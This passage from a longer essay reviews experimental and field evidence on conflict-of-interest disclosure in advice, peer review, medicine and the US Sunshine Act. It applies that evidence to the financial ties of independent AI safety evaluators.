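Their first experiment, with 97 pairs of people, gave advisers no choice. Advisers saw a large grid of dots and were told that 409 were filled in. The people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 for guessing the total to within ten. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 92 when they had to disclose their pay and 29 when they didn't.

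In the second experiment, advisers could accept the conflict and earn $10 for a guess at least 100 too high, or reject it and earn $5 for an accurate guess. Sixty-three percent accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average overstatement was 62 without disclosure and 8 with it. Among the people guessing, the share who were correct rose from 14% to 35%, and average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

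The third experiment, with 248 pairs, added voluntary disclosure:

| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average overstatement, in dots | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| People who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Nearly all of the improvement under compulsory disclosure came from advisers refusing the conflict. Those who accepted it overstated the number by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose, while those who refused it were almost exactly right. Because 16% of advisers accepted the conflict under compulsory disclosure and 39% accepted it otherwise, the average overstatements were about 23 and 57 dots.

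Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure here. Every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so, and 55% of those who had accepted it disclosed it. But the experimenters told people when their adviser had chosen not to disclose, so nobody could overlook the silence. No one gives such notice when AI evaluators say nothing about their ties. Sah and Loewenstein suggested that disclosure may need to be compulsory where the audience fails to draw the right conclusion from silence.

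The experiment also provides some evidence about moral licensing. Among advisers who had chosen to accept the conflict, disclosure didn't make the advice significantly worse. Sah and Loewenstein suggested that people find it harder to excuse bias that comes from their own choice. That is plausible, but advisers who accept a conflict knowing they must disclose it may differ from those who accept one in secret, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. Only 17 advisers in the second experiment had accepted a conflict they had to disclose.

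In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33, so refusing was not just a way to earn more. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, although the money at stake was a few dollars from strangers' research budgets, not several years' pay.

### Reputation, sanctions and professional norms

The coin-jar advisers had no reputation to lose, and nobody could penalise them for bad advice. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, also found that disclosure can lead to more biased reports, but the effect shrank or reversed once participants gained experience and could build reputations. In an earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2006), they suggested that the original result might come from using inexperienced participants and might matter less for professional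 auditors.

Koch and Schmidt also found a disadvantage of disclosure, since hiding the conflict could make it easier for advisers to build a reputation. This makes sense because people who don't know that an adviser has a reason to lie may take honest advice as a sign of an honest character, whereas a disclosed conflict gives them a reason to doubt even good advice.

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, studied punishment by pairing 202 students as investors and advisers for a single round. The investor had 100 points and could put any number of them into an asset with a hidden value between 1 and 100. If the investor guessed the value to within ten, the investment doubled; otherwise it halved. The adviser knew the value was between 26 and 50, but earned more when the investor guessed high, as long as the investor put something in.

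In half of the sessions, investors could also choose a sanction before learning the result. If they then lost money on the asset, they paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice had been more than ten away from the true value, which was 32. Church and Kuang measured bias as the distance between the advice and 38, the middle of the range that the adviser had seen:

| | Average bias | Investor's average earnings, in points |
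|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden, no sanctions | 20 | 93 |
| Conflict hidden, sanctions available | 20 | 102 |
| Conflict disclosed, no sanctions | 15 | 112 |
| Conflict disclosed, sanctions available | 10 | 134 |

Advice was significantly less biased when the conflict was disclosed and investors could sanction advisers than in the other three conditions. The threat of sanctions seems to have mattered more than their use, since only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict sanctioned a bad adviser, though doing so took a tenth of their starting points.

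Disclosure did not backfire even without sanctions. Bias fell from 20 to 15, which could have been chance, but it did not rise sharply as it had in Cain and his colleagues' experiment. Church and Kuang attributed this to investors' ability to decline the investment. When investors knew about the conflict and had no sanctions, 22% put nothing into the asset, which left the adviser without a bonus. None did so when the conflict was hidden. Estimators in Cain and his colleagues' coin-jar experiment had to make a guess and had little information besides the advice.

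Professional norms might also keep disclosure from backfiring. Sunita Sah argued in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) that disclosure reduces bias in professions with a strong rule of putting clients first, such as medicine. On this view, having to disclose a conflict reminds doctors of their duty to patients instead of excusing them from it. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) list this study, along with those of Koch and Schmidt and of Church and Kuang, among those in which disclosure improved advice.

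### Whether the audience can catch a lie

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argued that these more favourable experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying.

In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew the true value to within a very narrow range, and many gave advice outside it. The audience could often tell from the feedback between rounds that an adviser had lied, and a disclosed conflict is much more damaging just after that happens. The coin-jar advisers knew only that each jar held between $10 and $30, so an adviser who suggested $24 for a jar worth $18 could claim it was an honest mistake. Cain and Banker call this plausible deniability, and they think real advisers usually have it. For example, a doctor who prescribed too many opioids while consulting for the manufacturer may well have believed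 that the patients needed them.

They made a similar objection to Church and Kuang, who sanctioned biased advisers with automatic fines even if the investor couldn't tell the advice was biased. Church and Kuang had acknowledged this limitation. Outside the laboratory, a bad prediction may be due to bias or bad luck, so a biased adviser faces only some chance of a penalty.

Cain and Banker objected that some of Sah's designs varied two things at once. The medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, so recommending the other was plainly dishonest, while the financial advisers could have been honestly mistaken. Where she removed this difference, they said, the results showed only that medical norms and disclosure together reduce deliberate lying.

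Their critique is largely persuasive, though Cain was defending his own earlier findings. But deniability can't be the whole explanation. In the first *Nothing to Declare* experiment, advisers knew the exact number of dots, so every overstatement was a deliberate lie, and disclosure still made them lie more. The people they advised had no way to find out. Advisers seem to hold back when someone else might discover the truth and penalize them, not simply because they know it themselves.

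Advisers in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) had both a reputation and deniability. The 72 participants played repeated rounds in which two advisers each estimated the value of two jars of coins. People picked an adviser, read that adviser's estimates, chose a jar and kept its value. They then learned what their jar was worth, received a rough indication of the other jar's value, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. Advisers earned 75 cents each time someone picked them and another 50 cents if that person chose jar A. Better ratings made people considerably more likely to pick an adviser, so advisers had a good reason to be accurate.

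When the 50-cent bonus was secret, Deck and Tracy found no bias towards jar A. When the people they advised knew about it, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it was jar A than if it was jar B. The people who knew didn't give significantly lower ratings in response, and for any given pair of estimates they were more likely than people who didn't know about the bonus to choose jar A.

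This is the most worrying result for AI evaluation, because only concern for their reputation had kept the advisers honest until disclosure gave them an excuse for bias. But the bias was only about 3% of the value of a typical jar, and in some versions of the analysis it was only marginally significant. This result deserves less weight than the coin-jar and house-price results, which were much larger, although advisers in those experiments had less reason to care what people thought of them.

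### How AI evaluation compares

The table compares the main experiments with AI evaluation on the features that seem to matter most.

| Setting | Could advisers avoid the conflict? | Did they have a reputation to protect? | Could the audience detect bad advice? | Effect of disclosure on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | No | No | Partly, in later rounds | More biased |
| House prices | No | With one person, for four rounds | Partly, in later rounds | More biased |
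| Dots, no choice | No | No | No | More biased |
| Dots, with a choice | Yes | No | No | Less biased |
| Koch and Schmidt, with experience and reputation | No | Yes | Often | Smaller backfire, or less biased |
| Church and Kuang, with sanctions | No | No | Not directly, but fines were automatic | Less biased |
| Deck and Tracy | No | Yes | Only roughly | Slightly more biased |
| AI evaluation | Depends on the tie | Yes | Rarely, and slowly | Untested |

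AI evaluators can end some ties by selling listed shares, ending a consulting contract or putting off talks about a job. Having to publish such a tie might persuade them to end it, as it did in *Nothing to Declare*. Doing so might cost them less than in the experiment in one respect, since someone who sells shares at a fair price keeps the money and gives up only future gains. But nobody can undo a past job, and former OpenAI staff needed the company's help to sell their equity or get out of a non-disparagement promise. For those ties, the experiments with unavoidable conflicts are the better guide.

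Evaluators also deal with the same audience repeatedly and under their own names. METR and Apollo Research regularly publish reports, and critics such as Bak-Coleman look for connections that they have left out. This makes evaluators much more exposed than an anonymous student. However, in Deck and Tracy's experiment the people who relied on the advice also chose the adviser, whereas AI companies usually choose their own evaluators. An evaluator with a poor reputation among readers might therefore still get work, and one they admire for toughness might not.

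AI evaluation most resembles the coin-jar experiments in that evaluators can plausibly deny bias. The range of reasonable estimates in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was so wide that a biased evaluator could have chosen one near either end and defended it, especially with so much of the evidence redacted.

Feedback on evaluations of frontier AI is slower than in any of these experiments. The house-price participants learned the true price one round later. If an evaluator judges that a model carries a low risk of catastrophe and no catastrophe follows, the judgement may have been right, or everyone may have been lucky. Some findings are easier to check. A claim that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack may look wrong within weeks if somebody gets the model to carry one out, so an evaluator with an interest in reassuring people would have to be more careful with such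 a claim than with an estimate of long-term risk.

The experiments also leave out some protections that AI evaluation has. Coin-jar advisers worked alone, while most AI evaluations have several authors, and a colleague with no tie can object to an overly reassuring conclusion. This should limit moral licensing and strategic exaggeration, provided the colleagues look at the evidence themselves. Sah's argument about norms may apply too, since many evaluators took up the work out of worry about AI risk. But the field has no licensing body that could bar an evaluator for breaking its rules.

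The audience for AI evaluations is more varied than the participants in any of the laboratory experiments. Cain warned against concluding that disclosure generally does harm. He expected it to help people who know how much to discount biased advice, such as experienced investors and managers in government agencies, and to help patients and home buyers less. Staff at the AI Security Institute are closer to the first group because they can run their own tests and compare many evaluators' reports. A newspaper reader who sees one headline about one model has little basis for deciding how much to discount it, much like a student who saw the jar for ten seconds.

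## How readers, reviewers and patients respond to disclosures

Publishing an evaluator's ties helps readers only if they adjust their confidence in the findings by roughly the right amount. The students in the coin-jar experiment discounted biased advice too little. In other studies, doctors, peer reviewers and patients read disclosures more like those an AI evaluator might publish, and their responses ranged from a marked loss of confidence to no change.

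### How large the discount should be

In a hypothetical set of 200 new AI models, half are safe. An evaluator with no tie to the developer calls 90 of the 100 safe models safe, but also 20 of the 100 unsafe ones. A second evaluator, who has promised never to criticise the developer, calls 95 of the safe models safe, but also 60 of the unsafe ones. When the first evaluator calls a model safe, it is safe in 90 of 110 cases, so a reader should be 82% confident. When the second does, it is safe in 95 of 155 cases, so the reader should be only 61% confident.

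If 30% of evaluators are bound and readers can't tell which, readers should have 74% confidence in every "safe" verdict. That is 13 points more than a bound evaluator's verdict warrants and 8 points less than a free evaluator's, so evaluators without ties have a selfish reason to want everyone's ties published.

| | Known to be free | Known to be bound | Unknown, 30% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models called safe | 90% | 95% | 91.5% |
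| Unsafe models called safe | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Chance that a model called safe is safe | 82% | 61% | 74% |
| Chance that a model called unsafe is unsafe | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The exact match in the last row is a coincidence of the numbers, but readers usually have no reason to discount a bound evaluator's verdict that a model is unsafe, because the evaluator gave it despite the promise. Readers who trust everything from a bound evaluator less will undervalue these unfavorable reports, which were the hardest to write.

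How much a reader should discount a verdict because of a tie also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. If 90% of new models are safe, a "safe" verdict should leave the reader 98% confident when the evaluator has no tie and 93% confident when the evaluator has one. The tie then matters much less than it did at even odds.

The hardest figure to find out is the share of unsafe models that a bound evaluator passes. If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the evaluation, the bound evaluator's "safe" verdict would warrant 76% confidence if that share were 30% instead of 60%. If it were 90%, the verdict would warrant 51% confidence, barely more than the 50% readers would have without a report. A normal disclosure names the tie but omits this rate, so readers have to guess it.

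### Doctors reading about industry-funded drugs

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American internists to read three abstracts about trials of three invented drugs. One trial was rigorous, one middling and one weak. The researchers randomly varied the funding statement, so that one abstract named no funder, one named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and one named a large drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes the study's methods and results at length.

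The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, and were more willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in rigorous ones. But they rated company-funded trials lower regardless of rigour. Naming a company as the funder, rather than giving no funding statement, cut the odds that a doctor would see a trial as highly rigorous by 37%. It cut the odds of having confidence in the results by 29% and of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial as one from an NIH-funded trial.

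People disagreed about whether the doctors were right. Kesselheim and colleagues warned that excessive scepticism could keep good evidence from changing practice, and the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study argued that doctors should judge a trial by its full report. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended the doctors, arguing that even a full report can hide a lot. A company might leave out side effects or swap the main outcome for a more flattering one, and the trial would still look rigorous.

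This defence supports some discount but doesn't establish how much, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* pointed out. Cochrane found favourable results 1.27 times as often in industry-funded studies as in others, which gives a rough ceiling. Even if bias explains the whole gap, only about 21 of every 100 favourable industry results would not have appeared in independent studies. Reducing confidence by a fifth is therefore defensible, while halving it looks excessive. Willingness to prescribe is not quite the same as confidence, though, since a cautious doctor may believe a trial and still wait for another.

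It is more worrying that the doctors discounted strong and weak trials alike. Funding has less room to distort a large blinded trial than a small unblinded one. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to distrust a test score that anyone can reproduce as much as an evaluator's opinion about catastrophic risk. Still, some discount for rigorous trials is reasonable, because Cochrane found that standard quality checks did not explain the gap between industry studies and others.

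The doctors' study had nine authors, three of whom declared payments from drug companies or their trade association. The Incidental Economist did not think this made the study less credible. A reader who is wary because of the payments has more reason to doubt the study's warning about excessive scepticism, which suits the industry, than its finding that doctors distrust industry-funded trials.

Other experiments have not reliably found the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large impact on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about as reliable and relevant whether or not they knew that industry had funded it. Those who received visits from drug company representatives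 or money from drug companies found it more credible than their colleagues did. Readers' own ties may therefore affect how they respond to a disclosure. For example, an official who used to work at an AI company might see nothing unusual in an evaluator having done the same.

### Peer reviewers who saw the declarations

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested disclosure on reviewers making real decisions. Between 2014 and 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly assigned reviewers to receive or not receive the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations, which it emailed within a day of sending the manuscript. Reviewers didn't know the authors' names. The main analysis covered 888 manuscripts with at least one reviewer in each group.

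Reviewers rated each manuscript's desirability for publication from 1 to 5. When the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration gave an average of 2.96 and those who didn't gave 2.85. The difference could be chance, but the scores were higher with the declaration, and the 95% confidence interval includes a drop of at most 0.05 points. The journal's editors had typically said that a difference of 0.4 would be needed to change their decision. Reviewers who saw the declarations were no harsher on seven other measures, including how objectively the authors had interpreted their results.

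Of the reviewers who got an email and answered a later survey, 78% remembered the email. Reviewers considered conflicts important and strongly believed they could correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, they named almost exactly the score they had given.

The journal's form partly explains this, because it covered grants of every kind. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, 140 reported government funding and 115 reported commercial funding. Reviewers may be right to ignore a government grant, but they didn't mark down commercially funded papers either. Those papers averaged 2.88 when reviewers saw the disclosure and 2.85 when they didn't, although the smaller number of papers makes that comparison less precise.

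A publication rating is also an imperfect measure of belief, because a reviewer might trust a paper less and still think it should be published. The researchers did not analyse the wording of the reviews, which could have become more sceptical, but 81% of the reviewers they asked said the declaration had not affected their written report at all.

Another reason, John and colleagues suggested, is that nobody tells reviewers what to do about a conflict. They could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or consult another expert, but the profession has not agreed on which. Officials who learn that an AI evaluator owns shares in the developer would have the same problem. The researchers suggested, among other things, that editors routinely bring in an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods when a conflict is serious, so that the reviewers would not have to work out for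 themselves how much to discount the findings.

### Patients and their own doctors

Patients have more at stake than peer reviewers and are less able to check the work. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied 1,903 patients with appointments at the Cleveland Clinic, a large academic hospital in Ohio. Their doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients got an ordinary reminder letter, while others got one that also disclosed the payments. According to the trial's registration, Cleveland Clinic's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, the disclosure had four versions, which explained the risks of such payments, the benefits, both or neither.

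Patients who received a disclosure knew more about their doctor's payments, but they were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. Among the 867 patients who completed a survey afterwards, disclosure did not significantly change trust in the doctor or the hospital, and neither did explaining the risks. The study was planned to have an 82% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference on its trust scale, a little under half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller loss of trust.

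Keeping the appointment may have been sensible, because a patient who has waited weeks to see a specialist can't easily find another, and the payments may have had nothing to do with the treatment. Rodwin (2024), in *Clinician Conflicts of Interest at the Cleveland Clinic*, gives another explanation. Studies find that patients often understand that conflicts can sway doctors, but most believe their own doctor is an exception. Officials who have worked with an AI evaluator for years might believe the same about that evaluator.

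Patients who were unsure whether their doctor had ties trusted the doctor less, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice* (Derwin, Anand and colleagues, 2024). This resembles the free evaluator's fall from 82% to 74%, although patients who already distrusted their doctor may have been more likely to suspect a tie. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* linked the national publication of payments to lower trust even in doctors who may have received none.

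The wording of a disclosure can also discourage people from using it. The Cleveland Clinic's suggested text for patients' records states that the doctor's choice of product "was not influenced by" the relationship with the company. Rodwin objects that this assumes the answer to the question the disclosure raises. He would also prefer someone else to explain the tie, because doctors seldom think their own ties are dangerous and so tend to play them down. An AI evaluator should likewise leave out any assurance that a tie made no difference. It is more useful to tell readers what the evaluator worked on and who checked that work.

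### Discounts that are too large

People surveyed about trust often say that conflicts of interest reduce it substantially. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of the US public about economics papers. They counted financial, professional and ideological stakes as conflicts. On average, a conflict reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28%, though the figure varied a lot with the type of conflict. Using a model that also accounts for how common conflicts are, they estimated that readers value a conflicted paper at 61% of one without a conflict.

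They compared this estimate with citation patterns in economics, evidence from medicine and simulations with language models. These checks can show that the discount exists, but judging whether it is the right size would require knowing how often papers with conflicts of interest turn out to be wrong.

Citations are also hard to interpret. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, by Leuz, Malani and colleagues, found that medical articles with disclosed conflicts tended to get more citations. Controlling for the quality of the article and its authors reduced this association but did not remove it. Drug companies may seek out better researchers, so a tie can be a sign of skill as well as a reason for suspicion. The same could be true of an AI evaluator who learned the work inside a frontier company, in which case a reader who thinks only about bias would discount the evaluator's findings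 too much.

In the survey, trust in a paper's conclusions fell by about half when a disclosure revealed that a company or other data provider had the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when it revealed that the provider had waived this right, according to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. AI companies often have similar rights over evaluations, such as redaction rights. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators.

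Readers could reasonably halve their trust in a report that the company could veto, but that would be too much if the company could remove only trade secrets and the evaluator could still publish its verdict. If an evaluator discloses only "a right to review", readers may assume that the company has a veto. The 12% gain also gives companies a reason to waive rights they don't expect to use, and to let the evaluator disclose the waiver.

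Sah and Feiler provide the clearest evidence of over-correction. In six experiments with 1,766 participants, advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure made people think worse of the adviser's character and trust the adviser less, even when they had all the information they needed to judge the advice, and even when the advice went against the adviser's own interest. Readers would make a similar mistake if they distrusted a bound evaluator who called a model unsafe, since that verdict deserves 89% confidence whoever gives it. An evaluator who owns shares in a company and publishes a damaging report on it could lose money on the shares and also lose credibility for disclosing them.

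### Readers of AI evaluations

No published trial appears to have tested how people respond to the ties of AI researchers or evaluators. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct testing by the government. Independent evaluators therefore start with some public trust, but the polling does not show whether people would notice a tie or how much less they would trust an evaluation because of it.

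The studies from other fields suggest that people tend to ignore a disclosure when they have something else to rely on, such as a full manuscript or a doctor they already trust, and when nobody has told them how to use the disclosure. A government specialist reading a 100-page evaluation is in much the same position as the journal's reviewers.

Readers mostly discount a finding heavily when they see it in a short summary that makes the tie prominent and a researcher then asks how much they trust it. A news story about an evaluator's shares in an AI company would have a similar effect. Readers may be overstating some of this distrust, because, as John and colleagues point out, doctors know they are supposed to be suspicious of industry funding. The studies also differ in many other ways, so this pattern is a reasonable guess and not an established result.

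A trial could test fairly cheaply how disclosed ties affect people's judgments of AI evaluations. Researchers could give officials and members of the public real evaluations of older models, randomly vary the disclosed ties, and ask how likely each model was to have a particular dangerous capability. If they chose models whose capabilities later became clear, they could measure whether disclosure made people's estimates more accurate, rather than only making people less trusting.

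To judge the size of a tie, readers need to know at least what it is worth, whether it still exists, and what the person did on the evaluation. The Cleveland Clinic grades its doctors' ties similarly. On the scale Derwin and colleagues describe, $20,000 to $50,000 a year is low, while more than $100,000 a year or any equity in a small private company is high. A committee combines this grade with the medical risk of the treatment to decide whether a notice on the website is enough or the doctor must tell the patient directly. The committee found the website sufficient in about half of 157 cases. The hospital admits that its payment bands are largely arbitrary, but even such bands would help readers distinguish an AI evaluator who once took a small fee from one with $2 million in shares.

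Grades still don't measure how often evaluators with ties to AI companies would pass unsafe models. Measuring that directly would take more cases than the field has. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% pass rate among evaluators with ties from a 20% rate among those without, researchers would need verdicts on roughly 25 unsafe models from each group. If the rate among evaluators with ties were only 40%, researchers would need about 80 from each group. Someone would also have to establish afterwards that the models really were unsafe.

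A more practical approach is for a colleague without the tie to assess the same evidence before the two discuss it, and for the evaluator to publish both judgements. Suppose an evaluator with shares in a developer estimates that AI has sped up the developer's research by 1.3 times, and the colleague estimates 2 times. Readers could then see how much the estimate depended on who made it. One gap might be ordinary disagreement, but if evaluators with shares gave the more reassuring answer in report after report, readers could use the size of the gaps to adjust those evaluators' estimates.

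## Payment registers and missing declarations in medicine

The fourth premise of the case for compulsory disclosure is that it leads people to give up ties or behave better. American medicine has tested this on a large scale. Since 2013, drug and device companies have had to report what they pay doctors, and anyone can look up the payments. Researchers have compared this record with what doctors declare in journals, and the two often don't match.

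### The Open Payments register

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 US health-reform law, requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) summarises its terms. Companies report the value, nature and purpose of payments of $10 or more under three headings: general payments such as meals and consulting fees, research payments, and ownership interests. The federal agency that runs Medicare publishes the reports in Open Payments, a database anyone can search or download. A company that breaks the rules faces combined penalties of up to $1.15 million. The register expanded in 2021 to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

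Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the agency published the first batch on 30 September 2014. In the register's first decade, 57% of eligible doctors received at least one payment (Lexchin 2026, *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*). Most payments are small, and the median doctor's total for 2015 was $201.

Making companies report payments, instead of doctors, has several advantages. A company already has the payment in its accounts, while a doctor may forget a small gift such as a sandwich and has an obvious motive to omit a consulting fee. There are also far fewer companies than doctors to inspect, and doctors can't opt out of the register. In many other countries, the drug industry's own associations run the registers and let doctors opt out. Lexchin cites an estimate that only 55% of transfers in Britain appear under an individual's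 name.

Companies also make mistakes in the payments they report. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, a study of eye doctors who write clinical guidelines, warns that Open Payments may list a payment that the doctor turned down or that went to the doctor's employer. People listed in a register like this need a way to dispute what companies report about them.

### What happened to prescribing

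Several states tried disclosure before Congress did. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues studied two of the early laws, in Maine and West Virginia. They reasoned that doctors who feared exposure would prescribe fewer brand-name drugs and more generics. According to O'Reilly (2012), *Early sunshine laws show little effect on prescribing*, they compared Maine with New Hampshire and Rhode Island, and West Virginia with Kentucky and Delaware. The four comparison states had no disclosure laws. The researchers looked at statins and a common class of antidepressants because doctors could easily swap branded and generic versions.

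The laws made little difference. Prescribing of the branded antidepressants was 3.7 percentage points higher in Maine than in New Hampshire, and less than one point lower than in Rhode Island. The results for statins and for West Virginia also showed little effect.

Daniel Carlat, a psychiatrist who campaigned for disclosure, replied that these were "extremely weak" laws, and he had a point. This is how Cheng and colleagues describe them, alongside two stronger ones:

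| Law | Smallest payment reported | What the public could see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | $25 | Totals only, in a PDF | $1,000 plus legal fees |
| West Virginia | $100 | Totals only, without doctors' names | None defined |
| Massachusetts | $50 | Payments to named recipients, online | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Federal | $10 | Payments to named recipients, searchable and downloadable | Up to $1.15 million combined |

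O'Reilly gives higher thresholds for the first two states and says Maine released its data only on written request. By either account, a patient in West Virginia could not find out what a particular doctor had received, so the doctor had little to fear.

Massachusetts, whose law took effect in 2009, is a better test. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used an insurer's records to compare doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border in states without such a law. A release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), reports that prescriptions fell by 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for branded antidepressants and 31–32% for branded antipsychotics.

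Prescriptions for generic drugs in the same classes also fell, by 25–33%, which is harder to explain. Generic manufacturers seldom pay doctors, so one would expect a doctor who wanted to look less beholden to drug companies to prescribe more generics. Guo and co-authors conjectured that doctors had begun to watch their own behaviour and diagnose less freely. That may be right, but something else in Massachusetts could also have reduced both kinds of prescription. If an unrelated change had cut all prescriptions by 30%, the law would have had to cut the remaining branded prescriptions by only 29% to produce a total fall of 50%.

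Massachusetts also banned gifts to doctors and restricted meals until 2012. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which gift bans reduced the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. The Massachusetts figures therefore reflect the combined effect of disclosure and limits on gifts and meals, and an AI rule that only required disclosure should not be expected to have the same effect.

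The best evidence on disclosure alone comes from the federal law. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reversed the earlier comparison by using doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont as the control group for doctors in neighbouring counties of New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. Massachusetts and Vermont already published payments, so the federal law changed less there. The study followed 1,249 doctors from 2011 to 2015 and counted only new prescriptions for statins, since a refill involves less of a decision.

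The federal law reduced new prescriptions for branded statins by 7%, while those for generics hardly changed. Among the third of doctors whose patients had the highest drug spending beforehand, the fall was 15%. One would expect this pattern if disclosure discouraged favours to drug companies. The effect was small in absolute terms. Doctors in the newly covered states wrote about 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month for patients of the insurers in the data, so a 7% cut means roughly one fewer per doctor every three years.

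Most of the decline came after companies had begun to record payments but before the government had published any, so patients could not have caused it by reading the data. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, a study of the Massachusetts law by Chao and Larkin, also found that doctors changed their prescribing before the first data came out. Either the doctors expected to be embarrassed or the companies became more careful. Both explanations support the fourth premise, and neither requires readers to know how to adjust for a tie, a skill that the studies of doctors, reviewers and patients suggest they often lack.

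The latest study is less encouraging. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) used Medicare data on 1.25 million clinicians to study the 2021 expansion to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff, with doctors as the control group. They estimated that it raised the generic share of the newly covered staff's prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, which amounts to a cut of a little under 2% in branded prescriptions. The result was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but the researchers called it clinically insignificant.

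These results conflict less than they seem to. In Maine and West Virginia, the public could see almost nothing about individual doctors. The nurses and assistants had little to disclose, since those who took money from companies averaged about $500 a year, compared with $2,700 for doctors. They also had little room to change their prescribing, because 85% of their prescriptions were already generic. Disclosure had its clearest effect on doctors who had room to change and knew that a record would be published under their own names. Lexchin describes evidence that Open Payments has changed prescribing as "absent", but that overlooks the statin study.

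### What happened to the payments

For AI evaluators, it may matter more whether disclosure leads people to give up their ties. Carlat predicted in 2012 that fewer doctors would give paid lectures once the public could see the fees.

Cheng and colleagues studied what four large drug companies spent on doctors' meals and travel around the time the federal law took effect. They paired each of four states that had their own disclosure laws with a similar state that did not. If a state's law had already reduced payments, the federal law should have made less difference there. Travel payments fell by 44% in Maryland relative to Massachusetts, which the researchers took as a measure of the Massachusetts law's earlier effect. They found no significant effect on meals in any of the four states, or on travel in Maine, Minnesota or West Virginia, and concluded that only strict, well-enforced laws work.

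That conclusion is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. The estimates for travel in Maine (46%) and Minnesota (51%) were slightly larger than the one for Massachusetts, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance because each comparison involved two states over four years.

Other studies suggest that disclosure changed the size of payments more than their number. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that orthopaedic surgeons received more general payments after the federal law, mostly food and drink, but their median value fell. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, a 2017 working paper by Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, found that doctors who prescribed heavily continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees. Lexchin similarly reports that between 2014 and 2018 the share of doctors taking any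 money fell in every specialty, but those who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more.

Disclosure seems to have put some doctors off small payments, while the doctors companies most wanted to pay kept accepting them. UCLA Anderson Review quotes Chao and Larkin's conclusion that outright bans may be necessary because some doctors in Massachusetts were "immune to disclosure". An AI evaluator with $2 million in shares is more like a doctor who is paid well to give talks than one who accepts a free lunch. Selling shares costs less than giving up an income, but the medical evidence gives little reason to expect that a published list would be enough to make people sell large holdings.

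### Lower trust in doctors who took nothing

Publishing the payments may also have reduced trust in doctors with no ties. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* surveyed 1,388 adults who kept the same doctor, first as the initial data came out in September 2014 and again two years later. Trust in that doctor, which started at an average of 20.5 on a scale from 5 to 25, fell by 0.56 points relative to three states that already had disclosure laws.

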